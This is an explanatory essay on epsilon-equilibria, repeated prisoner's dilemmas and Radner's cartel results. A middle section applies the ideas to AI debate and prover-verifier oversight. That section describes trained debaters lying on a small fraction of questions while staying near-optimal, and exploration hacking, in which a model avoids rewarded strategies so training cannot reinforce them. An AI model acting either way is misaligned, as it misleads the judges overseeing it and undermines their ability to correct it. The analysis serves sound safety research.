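# Approximate equilibria that allow behavior no exact equilibrium allows

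## Exact equilibrium, approximate equilibrium and the claim about honest play

Game theory studies situations in which the result of each participant's choice depends on what the others choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own strategy. An epsilon-equilibrium is looser because it allows participants to have something to gain from such a change, as long as the gain is no more than a small amount, epsilon (ε). In many games the two concepts allow similar behavior, but in others an epsilon-equilibrium contains behavior that no exact equilibrium allows. The standard example is cooperation in every round of a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times.

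The difference between exact and approximate equilibria now matters in practice. Some AI researchers propose to keep powerful systems honest by making them compete in front of a weaker judge, and they try to prove that honest play is an equilibrium of the competition. But training produces nearly optimal play at best, and whether nearly optimal players are also nearly honest depends on the competition's epsilon-equilibria.

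### Nash equilibrium and epsilon-equilibrium

A game consists of its players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each player receives for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan of play. It may include random choices, in which case the payoff is an average over them. A strategy profile is one strategy for each player.

Let player 1 use strategy x and player 2 use strategy y, with payoffs u₁ and u₂. The profile (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium, or exact equilibrium, if

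u₁(x, y) ≥ u₁(x′, y) for every alternative x′, and

u₂(x, y) ≥ u₂(x, y′) for every alternative y′.

It is an epsilon-equilibrium if the same inequalities hold with some slack:

u₁(x, y) ≥ u₁(x′, y) − ε for every x′, and

u₂(x, y) ≥ u₂(x, y′) − ε for every y′.

The number ε is the tolerance. When it is zero, the two definitions coincide. Every Nash equilibrium is an epsilon-equilibrium at any tolerance, but the converse fails, and a game with two strategies per player shows how badly. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

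| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 99, 99 | 0, 50 |
| **Down** | 100, 0 | 10, 10 |

The row player does better with Down whatever the column player does, getting 100 instead of 99 against Left and 10 instead of 0 against Right. A column player who expects Down prefers Right. So (Down, Right) is the only Nash equilibrium. Each player gets 10 in it, and Up has probability zero.

In (Up, Left), both players earn 99. The column player would lose 49 by switching and the row player would gain 1, so the profile is an epsilon-equilibrium at any tolerance of 1 or more. Yet both players do the opposite of what they do in the exact equilibrium, and they earn nearly ten times as much. The column player could gain 10 by switching in (Down, Left) and 49 by switching in (Up, Right). The profile in which both players depart from the exact equilibrium therefore requires a smaller tolerance than either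 profile in which only one does.

A player can also stay within a small tolerance by playing a bad strategy only rarely. Suppose the row player always plays Down and the column player, who should play Right, plays Left one time in twenty. Left earns 10 less than Right against Down, so the average loss is 0.5, and the profile is an epsilon-equilibrium at that tolerance. Daskalakis (2013), in *On the Complexity of Approximating a Nash Equilibrium*, points out this weakness: a player can always include a poor strategy if its probability is small enough. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) also lists a stricter notion that addresses this, the well-supported equilibrium, in which every strategy a player uses with any probability must come within ε of the best. The occasional Left fails that test at any tolerance below 10. The more surprising case, (Up,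 Left), still passes at a tolerance of 1, since neither player randomizes there.

### Why the payoff scale matters

Whether a tolerance of 1 is small depends on the units. If the payoffs in the table are in dollars, (Up, Left) needs a tolerance of 100 when they are converted to cents. As Daskalakis describes, researchers usually rescale the payoffs to fit into an interval of length one before comparing tolerances. The interval can lie anywhere, because adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the gains from switching. On this scale, (Up, Left) needs a tolerance of 0.01.

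One can instead measure the forgone gain as a proportion of what the player earns, which can give a different result. Daskalakis compares a poker player who earns $1 million when another strategy would earn her $1.1 million with the same player losing $100,000 when she could break even. She forgoes $100,000 in both cases, but if she cares less about each extra dollar the richer she is, she has more reason to switch strategies in the second. The inequalities above use the absolute measure, which is the same in both cases.

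Rescaling does not remove every ambiguity. In a game of many rounds, the tolerance depends on whether payoff means the total or the average per round. Giving up one point over 100 rounds is a tolerance of 1 for the total and 0.01 for the average. Also, a tolerance of 0.01 is small only relative to the whole range of payoffs. If the table had a third row that gave both players −10,000 whatever the column player did, nobody would ever choose that row. But after rescaling, one hundredth of the range would equal 101 of the old points, and all four original profiles would be epsilon-equilibria at a tolerance of 0.01.

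### Zero-sum games, subgame perfection and commitment

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess. Every finite zero-sum game has a value, the expected payoff that each side can secure against any opponent. The game in the table is not zero-sum, because both players prefer (Up, Left) to (Down, Right). Much of the theory of AI debate concerns zero-sum games, so the lesson of the table does not automatically apply to that theory.

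In a game with several moves, a strategy includes plans for situations that may never come up. A player might threaten something ruinous to both sides, and if the threat deters the opponent, the player never has to carry it out and loses nothing by making it. A profile that includes such a threat can therefore be a Nash equilibrium. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a profile that is an equilibrium from every point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches, which excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out. In a finite game where everyone sees every move, one finds such an equilibrium by solving the last decisions first, then each earlier decision given the solutions to the later ones.

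A Stackelberg equilibrium describes a game in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds. Let r be the follower's rule, so that r(x) is the response to the leader's strategy x. The pair (x, r) is a Stackelberg equilibrium if

u₂(x′, r(x′)) ≥ u₂(x′, y′) for every x′ and every y′, and

u₁(x, r(x)) ≥ u₁(x′, r(x′)) for every x′.

The first line requires the follower to respond as well as possible to anything the leader might do, and the second requires the leader to choose as well as possible given those responses. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) defines an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium by subtracting the same small amount from the right-hand side of both lines.

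Commitment can make a move optimal even if no Nash equilibrium includes it. Suppose the row player must choose a row of the original table in full view before the column player moves. If the row player chooses Up, the column player responds with Left and the row player earns 99. If the row player chooses Down, the column player responds with Right and the row player earns only 10. Up is then the row player's exact optimum, although it appears in no Nash equilibrium. A claim that some conduct "is the equilibrium" therefore means little until we know who moves first and what each player can see.

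### Debate and prover-verifier games

Developers train AI systems largely by rewarding good outputs, which becomes difficult when people can't tell which outputs are good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second AI system to help with the judging. Two models see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each model is trained to maximize its chance of winning. After training, the developer can ask for an answer without running the debate.

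"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two models debating where someone should go on vacation. One says Alaska, the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches a point the judge can settle. If both models choose their moves well, the result is evidence about all the lines of argument they left out.

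The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regard whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical question. If it is, they hope that both models would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, and that gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small repeated adjustments, would be able to find approximate equilibria.

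A prover-verifier game has one arguer instead of two. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version in which a trusted but limited model, the verifier, has to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. A stronger, untrusted model, the prover, is rewarded when the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is correct. In one task, the verifier had to detect a blue plus sign in an image. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to check that spot. When the image had no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most plus-like patch, and the verifier rejected it.

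This game is not zero-sum, because the prover and verifier want the same answer when the correct answer is yes. In either kind of game, the designer wants the protocol to have two properties from the theory of proofs. It should be complete, meaning that a player can successfully defend true claims, and sound, meaning that false claims fail against a competent challenger or verifier.

### From honest equilibrium to honest systems

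The case for using such games as oversight comes down to an inference:

1. Honest play is the equilibrium of the oversight game.
2. Training brings the players near to optimal payoff.
3. Therefore the trained players are nearly honest.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, come closest to spelling out the inference. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Theirs concerns a model that learns through debate and then does AI research inside a company. Two of its main claims are that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, and that in any such equilibrium the model makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases. They define honesty as giving correct answers. Their argument is more careful than the bare inference because the second claim already covers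 approximate equilibria, and they ask for a proof of it. They also say that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

Researchers have proposed versions of the first step that differ in strength. Irving and colleagues hoped that every Nash equilibrium would be truthful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work with Stackelberg equilibria in which the answering model leads. They prove that its answers are correct on all but a small fraction of questions if the tolerance is small enough and the arguments do not depend on tiny errors in their parts. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) cover the same class of problems with a protocol that makes honesty a dominant strategy (one that is best against every opponent) on each individual question.

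Dominance alone does not settle the matter. Down is a dominant strategy in the table, but (Up, Left) is still an epsilon-equilibrium. We also need to know how much a player loses by abandoning the dominant strategy. Li and colleagues partly address this by showing that an honest debater who challenges a false claim wins with overwhelming probability.

The second step refers to nearness because, as Buhl and colleagues put it, convergence to a precise equilibrium is intractable. One reason is that a model learns its payoffs from a limited sample of debates, so in effect it plays an estimated game. If every estimated payoff lies within some distance of the true one, a player at an exact equilibrium of the estimated game may still be able to gain up to twice that distance in the true game by switching strategies, since the estimates may overrate the current strategy and underrate the alternative.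 *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) proves the general result that equilibria of a close approximation are approximate equilibria of the original game. In the table, errors of half a point are enough to make (Up, Left) an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, since the row player's payoffs of 99 and 100 against Left could both be estimated as 99.5.

Noise in the reward has the same effect. Judges make mistakes, and so do the models that developers train to imitate judges when human time is too expensive. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out during training, though some of their effect will remain after a finite run. Systematic mistakes are worse. If a judge reliably accepts a certain kind of false argument, the payoffs of the game change, and even the exact equilibrium may be dishonest. Longer training will not fix this, because the failure is in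 the first step.

The search for better strategies is limited too. A computer can solve a small zero-sum game from its table of payoffs, but the strategies in a debate are neural networks, and nobody can list them all. Gradient descent can stop at a strategy that no small change improves, even though a very different one would earn more. Buhl and colleagues are most concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain well-rewarded strategies so that training will not reinforce them. They had some ideas for ruling it out but no robust method. When it happens, training looks finished, but the players may still be far from an approximate equilibrium with a small tolerance.

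Suppose both premises hold. The third step then infers similar conduct from similar payoffs, but the definition of an epsilon-equilibrium restricts only payoffs. How much this restricts lying depends on how much a lie lowers the debater's payoff. Suppose that payoff is the debater's win rate over all questions, and that a lie lowers its chance of winning the question by 0.5. A debater within 0.01 of its best possible win rate can then lie on at most 2 percent of questions. If a lie lowers the chance by only 0.01, the same debater can lie on every question.

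The 2 percent may include harmful errors. To be safe, Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error has the worst possible consequences, so they limit their argument to settings where a few errors cannot do unacceptable damage.

How much a player loses by lying also depends on the opponent, who is only nearly optimal too. In the table, playing Up lowers the row player's payoff by 10 if the opponent plays Right, but by only 1 if the opponent plays Left. Similarly, a model loses less by lying in a debate when the other model has become worse at exposing lies, which may well happen if it rarely encounters them. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that models might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose the first time an opponent's play fluctuates toward dishonesty.

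## Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of known length

In the table of the previous section, (Up, Left) needed a tolerance of only 1 because Up gave the row player almost as much as Down against Left. Most conflicts between private and common interest need a larger tolerance. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player gains a lot by betraying a cooperative partner, so mutual cooperation in a single round is far from an equilibrium. But when two players meet for a known number of rounds, the total at stake grows with every round, while the most that either can gain by breaking a cooperative arrangement stays the same.

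The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects, each of whom can get a lighter sentence by confessing. In its general form, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff again comes first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates and 1 more if the other player defects, so it is a dominant strategy. In a single round, mutual cooperation is an epsilon-equilibrium only at a tolerance of 2 or more. That is a large tolerance, equal to two fifths of the difference between the lowest and highest payoffs.

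The same players now play T rounds. Both know T from the start, and each sees the other's action after every round. Payoffs are averages per round unless stated otherwise.

### Why exact equilibrium rules out cooperation

The usual argument is backward induction. In the last round, there is no later play to influence, so both players defect whatever has happened before. In the round before that, they know that nothing they do will change the last round, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is therefore for both players to defect in every round after every history.

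A different argument rules out cooperation in the other Nash equilibria as well, even though these can include threats that a player would not want to carry out.

Suppose that cooperation occurs with positive probability in some Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed. Then there is a last round, t, in which some player cooperates with positive probability. After round t, both players always defect and earn exactly 1 per round. Now suppose that whenever this player would have cooperated in round t, she instead defects and keeps defecting until the end. In round t she gains 2 if the other player cooperates and 1 if he defects. She loses nothing afterwards, because a player who defects earns at least 1 in each round, however the other player responds. The change raises her expected payoff, so the profile was not a Nash equilibrium.

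The proof works because a player who defects gets at least 1, the payoff from mutual defection, whatever the opponent does. Threats of punishment therefore can't deter a player who already expects 1 in every later round. The conclusion fails if a harsher punishment is available. For example, a third move, Ruin, could give −11 to anyone who plays it and −10 to a player who does not play it but whose opponent does. Ruin is always worse than defecting, so backward induction still leaves only defection. But both players could plan to cooperate until the last round and defect there, each threatening to play Ruin for the rest of the game if the other defects early. A player who defects in the second-to-last round would gain 2 in that round and lose 11 in the last. These plans form a Nash equilibrium with cooperation in every round but the last, although it is not subgame-perfect.

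In the ordinary dilemma, Nash equilibria can differ only in plans that the players never use. In a two-round game, for example, a player might defect in the first round and plan to cooperate in the second only if she herself cooperated in the first. That plan is foolish, but it does not lower her payoff, and an opponent who always defects cannot exploit it.

### What a player gains by breaking the trigger

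A player with a trigger strategy cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. If both players use it, they cooperate in every round and each earn an average of 3 per round. To find the tolerance this requires, we need one player's best alternative when the other keeps to the trigger strategy.

Suppose a player first defects in round k. She earns 3 in each of the k − 1 rounds before it, 5 in round k, and at most 1 in each of the T − k rounds after it. Her total is

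3(k − 1) + 5 + (T − k) = T + 2k + 2.

Cooperating throughout would have earned her 3T, so her gain is 2 − 2(T − k). Each additional round of punishment costs her 2. With 200 rounds, the results are:

| First defection | Total payoff | Gain compared with 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 200 | 602 | 2 |
| Round 199 | 600 | 0 |
| Round 198 | 598 | −2 |
| Round 100 | 402 | −198 |
| Round 1 | 204 | −396 |

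Choosing the round at random cannot do better than choosing the best round. The largest gain is therefore 2 in total, or 2/T per round, and full cooperation is an epsilon-equilibrium when the tolerance is at least 2/T. With 200 rounds, the required tolerance is 0.01, or 0.2 percent of the range of payoffs. The players earn an average of 3 per round, compared with 1 in every exact equilibrium.

The tolerance would support little cooperation without the trigger. If both players cooperated unconditionally, either could defect in all 200 rounds and gain 2 each time, so the profile would need an average tolerance of 2 per round, the same as in a one-round game. The trigger makes early defection unprofitable, so the tolerance has to cover only the gain from defecting in the last round, after which there is no chance to punish.

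A tolerance of 0.01 also stops the unraveling that backward induction describes. A player who expects the other to defect in round 200 wants to defect in round 199, and so on, but with this tolerance the players need not defect even in round 200. They can also start defecting in any earlier round. Suppose both players cooperate through round m and defect afterwards, and any earlier defection triggers defection for the rest of the game. The best deviation is to defect in round m, which gains 2 whatever m is. Cooperating for one round, 50 rounds or all 200 therefore requires the same tolerance, and defecting throughout requires none. Since all of these are approximate equilibria, the concept allows cooperation but does not predict it.

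In total payoff, the trigger strategies need a tolerance of 2 at any length, even in a one-round game, where there is nothing to trigger and the players simply ignore a dominant strategy. Length therefore helps to explain cooperation only if players judge what they forgo against the size of the whole game, as averaging does. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, warn that a small average loss can be a large total loss in a long game. An average of 0.01 over a million rounds is 10,000. They therefore also study profiles that keep the total forgone gain under a fixed limit, and the trigger strategies meet a limit of 2. They also warn that even a fixed total can be large compared with what is left to earn near the end, which matters if one measures the tolerance at each decision.

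Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, analyze a dilemma in which players give less weight to each later round instead of averaging payoffs over all rounds. If the game is long enough, the gain from defecting in the last round is small when valued from the start, and trigger strategies form an approximate equilibrium for any given tolerance.

Mailath and colleagues also prove that in any fixed finite game, a small enough tolerance leaves only subgame-perfect equilibria among the pure profiles, if players must be within the tolerance after every history. They reconcile this with cooperation in the finitely repeated dilemma, which can survive at arbitrarily small tolerances if the game gets longer as the tolerance shrinks. With the payoffs used here, a tolerance of 0.01 needs 200 rounds and 0.001 needs 2,000.

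### The smallest tolerance that allows any cooperation

Full cooperation under trigger strategies needs a tolerance of 2/T, but some other profiles need less. A pure profile, in which nobody randomizes, needs at least 1/T if it includes any cooperation. As in the earlier proof, a player who cooperates in the last round with any cooperation could instead defect then and in every later round. She would gain at least 1 in that round and lose nothing later, so the tolerance must be at least 1 in total, or 1/T on average. If both players cooperate in that round, the gain is 2 and the lower limit rises to 2/T.

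A tolerance of exactly 1/T allows almost complete cooperation if the players arrange the ending carefully. In a game of 200 rounds, for example, both players cooperate through round 198. In round 199 only the column player cooperates, and in round 200 only the row player does. If either player departs from this plan, both defect from then on.

Each player earns 5 points in total over the last two rounds, compared with 2 under mutual defection. Defecting in round 198 would gain a player 2 points but lose the extra 3. The column player could gain 1 by defecting in round 199, but would then lose 4 in round 200. The only profitable deviation is therefore for the row player to defect in round 200, which earns 1 instead of 0. The profile thus requires a tolerance of 1 in total, or 0.005 per round, and each player earns 599 points, compared with 600 under full cooperation.

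With 200 rounds, a pure profile with a tolerance below 0.005 has no cooperation on its path, while a tolerance of 0.005 allows mutual cooperation in 99 percent of rounds. If players can randomize, some cooperation can occur at any positive tolerance. For example, a player who faces permanent defection and cooperates in the last round with probability 0.2 loses an average of only 0.001 per round.

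### Radner's cartels

Roy Radner first obtained this kind of result for business cartels, in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980). The paper starts from a model that Augustin Cournot published in 1838, in which a fixed number of firms make the same product, each chooses how much to produce, and total output determines the price. In a Cournot equilibrium, no firm can raise its profit by changing only its own output. The firms would all earn more by restricting output together, as a cartel, but each would then gain by producing more, so they are in much the same position as the players in the dilemma.

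In Radner's model, as Vienneau (2013) describes it in *Perfect Competition Is The Same As Monopoly If You Do The Math*, an industry exists for a known number of periods, its lifetime. Each firm's strategy sets its output in a period based on what all the firms produced in earlier periods, and nobody can enforce an agreement. The tolerance applies to a firm's average profit per period. To compare industries of different sizes, Radner lets the price depend on the average output per firm, so the number of customers in effect grows with the number of firms.

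He showed that if the lifetime is long compared with the number of firms, there are epsilon-equilibria in which a cartel lasts for any given duration. If the number of firms is large compared with the lifetime, all epsilon-equilibria are close to the competitive equilibrium, in which firms treat the price as given.

A simple case shows why the comparison between firms and periods matters. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 1 minus the average output. A cartel maximizes profit when each firm produces 1/2, which gives a price of 1/2 and a profit of 1/4 per firm in each period. If the others keep to this, one of n firms does best by producing (n + 1)/4, and its gain in that period is

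(n − 1)² / 16n.

For large n this gain is roughly n/16. It grows with the number of firms because one firm's extra output hardly moves the average output. If all firms return to the Cournot equilibrium for good after any breach, a firm that breaks the cartel early loses later cartel profits. The best time to break it is therefore the cartel's last period, and the tolerance must cover one such gain averaged over all periods of the game.

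| Firms | Gain from breaking the cartel in its last period | Lifetime needed at a tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 4 periods |
| 10 | 0.51 | 51 periods |
| 100 | 6.13 | 613 periods |

With very many firms, no punishment can deter a firm from breaking the cartel. If there are 1,000 firms and the market lasts 200 periods, a firm that breaks the cartel in the first period gains about 62, more than the 50 it would earn by staying in the cartel for all 200. The example exaggerates how quickly deterrence fails as the number of firms grows, because it lets the firm expand output 500-fold at no cost. If each firm had a fixed capacity, the gain would stop growing with the number of firms.

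Firms can choose from a continuous range of outputs, which makes collusion easier still. In the Cournot equilibrium of the same example, two firms each produce 2/3. If both cut output by 0.01, each earns about 0.0032 more per period, while either could gain at most about 0.0001 by deviating. A tiny tolerance therefore supports a slightly better outcome at the end of the game, the prospect of losing that outcome can support a larger cut in the period before, and so on. Benoît and Krishna report a theorem by Chou and Geanakoplos that, in games with continuous choices and an inefficient equilibrium, any positive limit on the total forgone gain is enough to support cooperation, provided the game is long enough and the players are patient.

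### Why firms might accept nearly optimal profits

Radner's results assume that firms will settle for responses close to the best. Vienneau connects this assumption to the textbook theory of perfect competition, in which managers take the price as given even though each firm's output affects it slightly. Their decisions are therefore only nearly optimal, and epsilon-equilibrium makes this approximation explicit.

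On this view, it would be inconsistent to accept the approximation when it produces competition and reject it when it produces collusion. In the linear example, if every firm produces the competitive output of 1, the price is zero, and a single firm could earn 1/(4n) per period by cutting its output to 1/2. With 25 firms, the competitive outcome therefore needs a tolerance of 0.01. If the firms' lifetime is 144 periods or more, the full cartel is also an epsilon-equilibrium at that tolerance, so the same firms can end up at either the monopoly price or a price of zero.

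Sixteen years later, in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, Radner (1996) gave a broader account of why firms do not fully optimize. Gathering, storing, processing and communicating information are all costly. Delay is costly too: if it takes a year to process sales figures, the production plan is probably obsolete before it is finished. Extra processors help only up to a point, because the time needed still grows with the size of the problem. Radner distinguishes these costs, which standard decision theory can in principle accommodate, from the deeper limitation that people do not know everything that follows from what they know.

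These reasons fit an oligopoly better than they fit the repeated dilemma. Finding the best response to several firms' strategies over hundreds of periods may well cost more than it brings in. But a player can easily see that defecting in the last round of a dilemma raises the payoff by 2. A player who cooperates there must have some other reason, such as a loss from changing an established routine. If that loss is at least 2 in total, the trigger strategies become an exact equilibrium of the game that includes it, and the tolerance only stands in for a payoff missing from the original table. Other explanations of cooperation change the players' information or abilities instead.

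In the 1996 essay, Radner also writes that many game-theoretic models of organizations have so many equilibria that they predict very little, a problem he calls indeterminacy. The cartel result has this problem too, because it permits a cartel of any duration, so economists can't use it to predict how long an actual cartel will last.

### When cooperation needs no tolerance

If the game has no last round, cooperation can be an exact equilibrium. The proof against cooperation starts from the last round in which anyone cooperates, and an infinitely repeated game may have no such round. Benoît and Krishna note that the infinity need not be literal. The usual model discounts payoffs by a constant factor, δ, each round, and δ can also stand for the probability that the game continues after each round.

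Suppose the dilemma continues after each round with probability 0.995, so its expected length is 200 rounds. A player who follows the trigger strategy against another expects a total of 600. One who defects at once expects 5 in that round and 1 in each of an expected 199 further rounds, for a total of 204. The totals are the same for a first-round defection in a game of exactly 200 rounds. In that game, the loss from defecting shrinks as the end approaches, and defecting in the last round gains 2. With a constant chance of continuing, the expected number of remaining rounds never changes, so the loss stays at 396.

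Cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total and defection is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the probability of another round. Cooperation is worth at least as much as defection when δ is 1/2 or more. Two players who expect two rounds on average can therefore cooperate in an exact equilibrium, though players who know they have exactly 200 rounds cannot. The equilibrium is also subgame-perfect, because the punishment, permanent mutual defection, is itself an equilibrium.

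The general version of this result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. If the players are patient enough, exact equilibria can achieve every combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than their opponents can hold them to, which is 1 in the dilemma. Games with more than two players must also meet some mild conditions. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium, so the infinite game is indeterminate, like Radner's long finite one.

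Benoît and Krishna argue that the contrast between finite and infinite games is less basic than it looks. They treat every repeated game as a finite stretch followed by an end-game, and show that players can cooperate in the first part if they can be punished severely enough in the end-game. A tolerance makes such punishment possible because it permits several endings, some better for a player than others. An infinite future can also make it possible, as can a single round with more than one equilibrium. If every player does better in one of those equilibria than in another, cooperation is possible in an exact equilibrium of a long finite game. Exact equilibrium rules out cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma because a single round has only one equilibrium.

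An infinite future does not always make cooperation possible either. In one of Benoît and Krishna's examples, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, a lone cooperator gets −3, and the probability of continuing starts near 1 and falls toward 1/2 without reaching it. Late in this game, the expected payoff from cooperating in all future rounds is only slightly more than 2. If a lone defector gets 5, defecting gains 3, so cooperation fails in the late rounds and therefore in every earlier round. Cooperation remains possible if a lone defector gets 4, because the gain is then only 2.

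## Measuring the tolerance before play or at each decision

When two players cooperate throughout a 200-round prisoner's dilemma, each passes up a gain of 2 points in the last round, which averages 0.01 per round over the whole game. But a player who has reached round 200 has only that round left and must choose between 3 points and 5, so it would be odd to call 3 nearly optimal.

The same behavior can therefore fall within the tolerance or exceed it, depending on when the loss is measured. An ex ante tolerance applies to expected payoff before play starts, so losses at late or rare decisions count for little. A contemporaneous tolerance applies at each decision, to the payoff still to come.

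### Three measures for one game

Suppose the dilemma runs for 1,000 rounds, with the same payoffs as before and a tolerance of 0.01. If the tolerance applies to the average over the whole game, a player may forgo up to 10 points in total at any stage. The trigger strategies require forgoing only 2 points, so cooperation can last to the end.

Radner's 1980 paper contains another measure, as Mailath and colleagues point out. In each round, a player looks at her average payoff over that round and all later ones. The number of points she may forgo is 0.01 times the number of rounds left, so it shrinks as the game goes on.

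Suppose both players cooperate through round m and defect afterwards, with the usual trigger against earlier defection. In round m, 1,001 − m rounds are left, including round m. Defecting there gains 2 points, or 2/(1,001 − m) per remaining round. This is within the tolerance if at least 200 rounds are left, so the players can cooperate for at most 801 rounds and defect for the last 199.

In general, cooperation under these strategies stops when about 2/ε rounds are left, whatever the length of the game. Players cooperate for the first 9,801 rounds of a 10,000-round game, but they never cooperate in a game with fewer than 200 rounds.

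The 199 rounds of defection don't lead players to defect earlier. A player who defects in round 801 gains 2 points and loses nothing later, but 2 points averaged over 200 rounds is just within the tolerance.

The players can keep cooperating longer with the uneven ending from the previous section. Both cooperate through round 899, only the column player cooperates in round 900, and only the row player cooperates in round 901. The row player gives up 1 point in round 901, which is again 0.01 per round over the 100 remaining rounds.

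If the tolerance applies to the total payoff still to come, without dividing it by anything, both players defect in round 1,000 whatever has happened before, because cooperating there loses a player at least 1 point, far more than the tolerance of 0.01. Backward induction then leads to defection in every round, as it does with no tolerance. This holds for any tolerance below 1 and any number of rounds, but only for pure profiles, because players who randomize can still cooperate occasionally.

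| Payoff to which the tolerance of 0.01 applies | Points a player may forgo in round 1 | In round 801 | In round 1,000 | Rounds of mutual cooperation under trigger strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole game | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Average over the remaining rounds | 10 | 2 | 0.01 | 801 |
| Total still to come | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

When every round counts equally, the bottom row shows only the effect of a much smaller allowance, because a tolerance of 0.01 on the whole-game average is the same as a tolerance of 10 points on the total. With discounting, no single factor converts one measure into the other.

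### The contemporaneous definition and the role of discounting

A history h is a record of everything the players have done up to some point. Write u₁(x, y | h) for player 1's payoff from that point on, valued at that point, when the players use strategies x and y. The profile (x, y) is a contemporaneous perfect epsilon-equilibrium, in the definition by Mailath and colleagues, if

u₁(x, y | h) ≥ u₁(x′, y | h) − ε for every history h and every alternative x′,

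and the same holds for player 2. The histories include those that play never reaches. At a tolerance of zero, the definition is that of a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Radner's ex ante version also checks every history, but it converts the gain into its value at the start of the game. If players discount each round by a factor δ relative to the round before, a gain that becomes available after t rounds counts only δᵗ times as much. The condition is then

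δᵗ × [u₁(x′, y | h) − u₁(x, y | h)] ≤ ε.

Since δᵗ is never more than 1, any profile that meets the contemporaneous condition also meets the ex ante one. The converse fails because δᵗ becomes tiny as t grows, so the loss from a large mistake in the distant future can be negligible when discounted to today.

A one-player game shows this most clearly. In each period, the player either continues and receives 0 or ends the game and loses 1, so she should continue forever. Suppose she plans to continue for 459 periods and then end the game. With a discount factor δ of 0.99, that loss is 0.0099 when discounted to the start, so an ex ante tolerance of 0.01 allows the plan. A contemporaneous tolerance below 1 rules it out, because she loses the full 1 when she ends the game. Reducing the ex ante tolerance to 0.001 still allows her to end the game, but only after at least 688 periods.

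In the repeated dilemma, the corresponding mistake is cooperation in the last round. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gain from defecting there, discounted to the start of the game, is below 0.01 if the game has at least 529 rounds. With a factor of 0.999, the game needs at least 5,297 rounds. Patience usually helps cooperation because patient players care more about future punishment. But they also care more about the gain from defecting in the last round, where nobody can punish them, so the game must be longer before that gain falls within the tolerance.

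Suppose payoffs in each period are bounded and players discount. If a sequence of either kind of equilibrium converges as the tolerance shrinks to zero, its limit is subgame-perfect. In the one-player game, the pointless payment moves further into the future as the tolerance shrinks, and disappears in the limit. But however small a positive ex ante tolerance is, some plan satisfies it and still wastes a full point on the day of payment.

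The two measures can remain different more strikingly when payoffs are unbounded. In another of Mailath and colleagues' examples, a pot of money starts at 2 and grows as fast as the two players discount it. In each period, either player can take or pass, and the first take ends the game. A player who takes alone gets half the pot, and the other gets nothing. If both take at once, they split the pot after paying a cost of 1.

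Let δ be 0.9. If both players plan to take the pot in some later period, each could instead take it one period earlier and avoid sharing the cost. Valued at that moment, the gain from doing so is 0.45, however long they have waited. Valued from the start of play, the gain shrinks as the wait grows, and it is below 0.01 for any wait of 38 periods or more. An ex ante tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows them to leave the pot alone that long. At any contemporaneous tolerance below 0.45, the only pure equilibrium is for both to take immediately.

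Ex ante tolerance also connects finite games with infinite ones. Mailath and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine about games where the distant future matters little. In these games, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the infinite game is the limit of ex ante approximate equilibria of longer and longer finite versions, with tolerances that shrink to zero. Trigger strategies in the infinitely repeated dilemma are one example. Contemporaneous tolerance doesn't connect the games in this way, because every finite version of the dilemma allows only defection at small tolerances.

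### Who would tolerate such losses?

Both measures raise a question about how far ahead the players look and whether they can change strategy during play. In the 2002 version of their paper, Mailath and colleagues consider a player in the finite dilemma who can calculate exactly but is content to be within the ex ante tolerance. She calculates her payoffs assuming that her partner will follow the trigger strategy to the end. If she looked ahead, she would see that he will have good reason to abandon it in the last round. Perhaps she does not look ahead, but then it is strange that she can compare the payoffs of entire strategies. Or perhaps neither player can change strategy once the game has begun, but then it is unclear why anyone should check whether their plans remain sensible after every history.

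Players with a contemporaneous tolerance do look ahead, but it is hard to say why they would choose anything but the best option. A player who knows that an option's payoff is within 0.01 of the best has usually already found the best option and could choose it instead.

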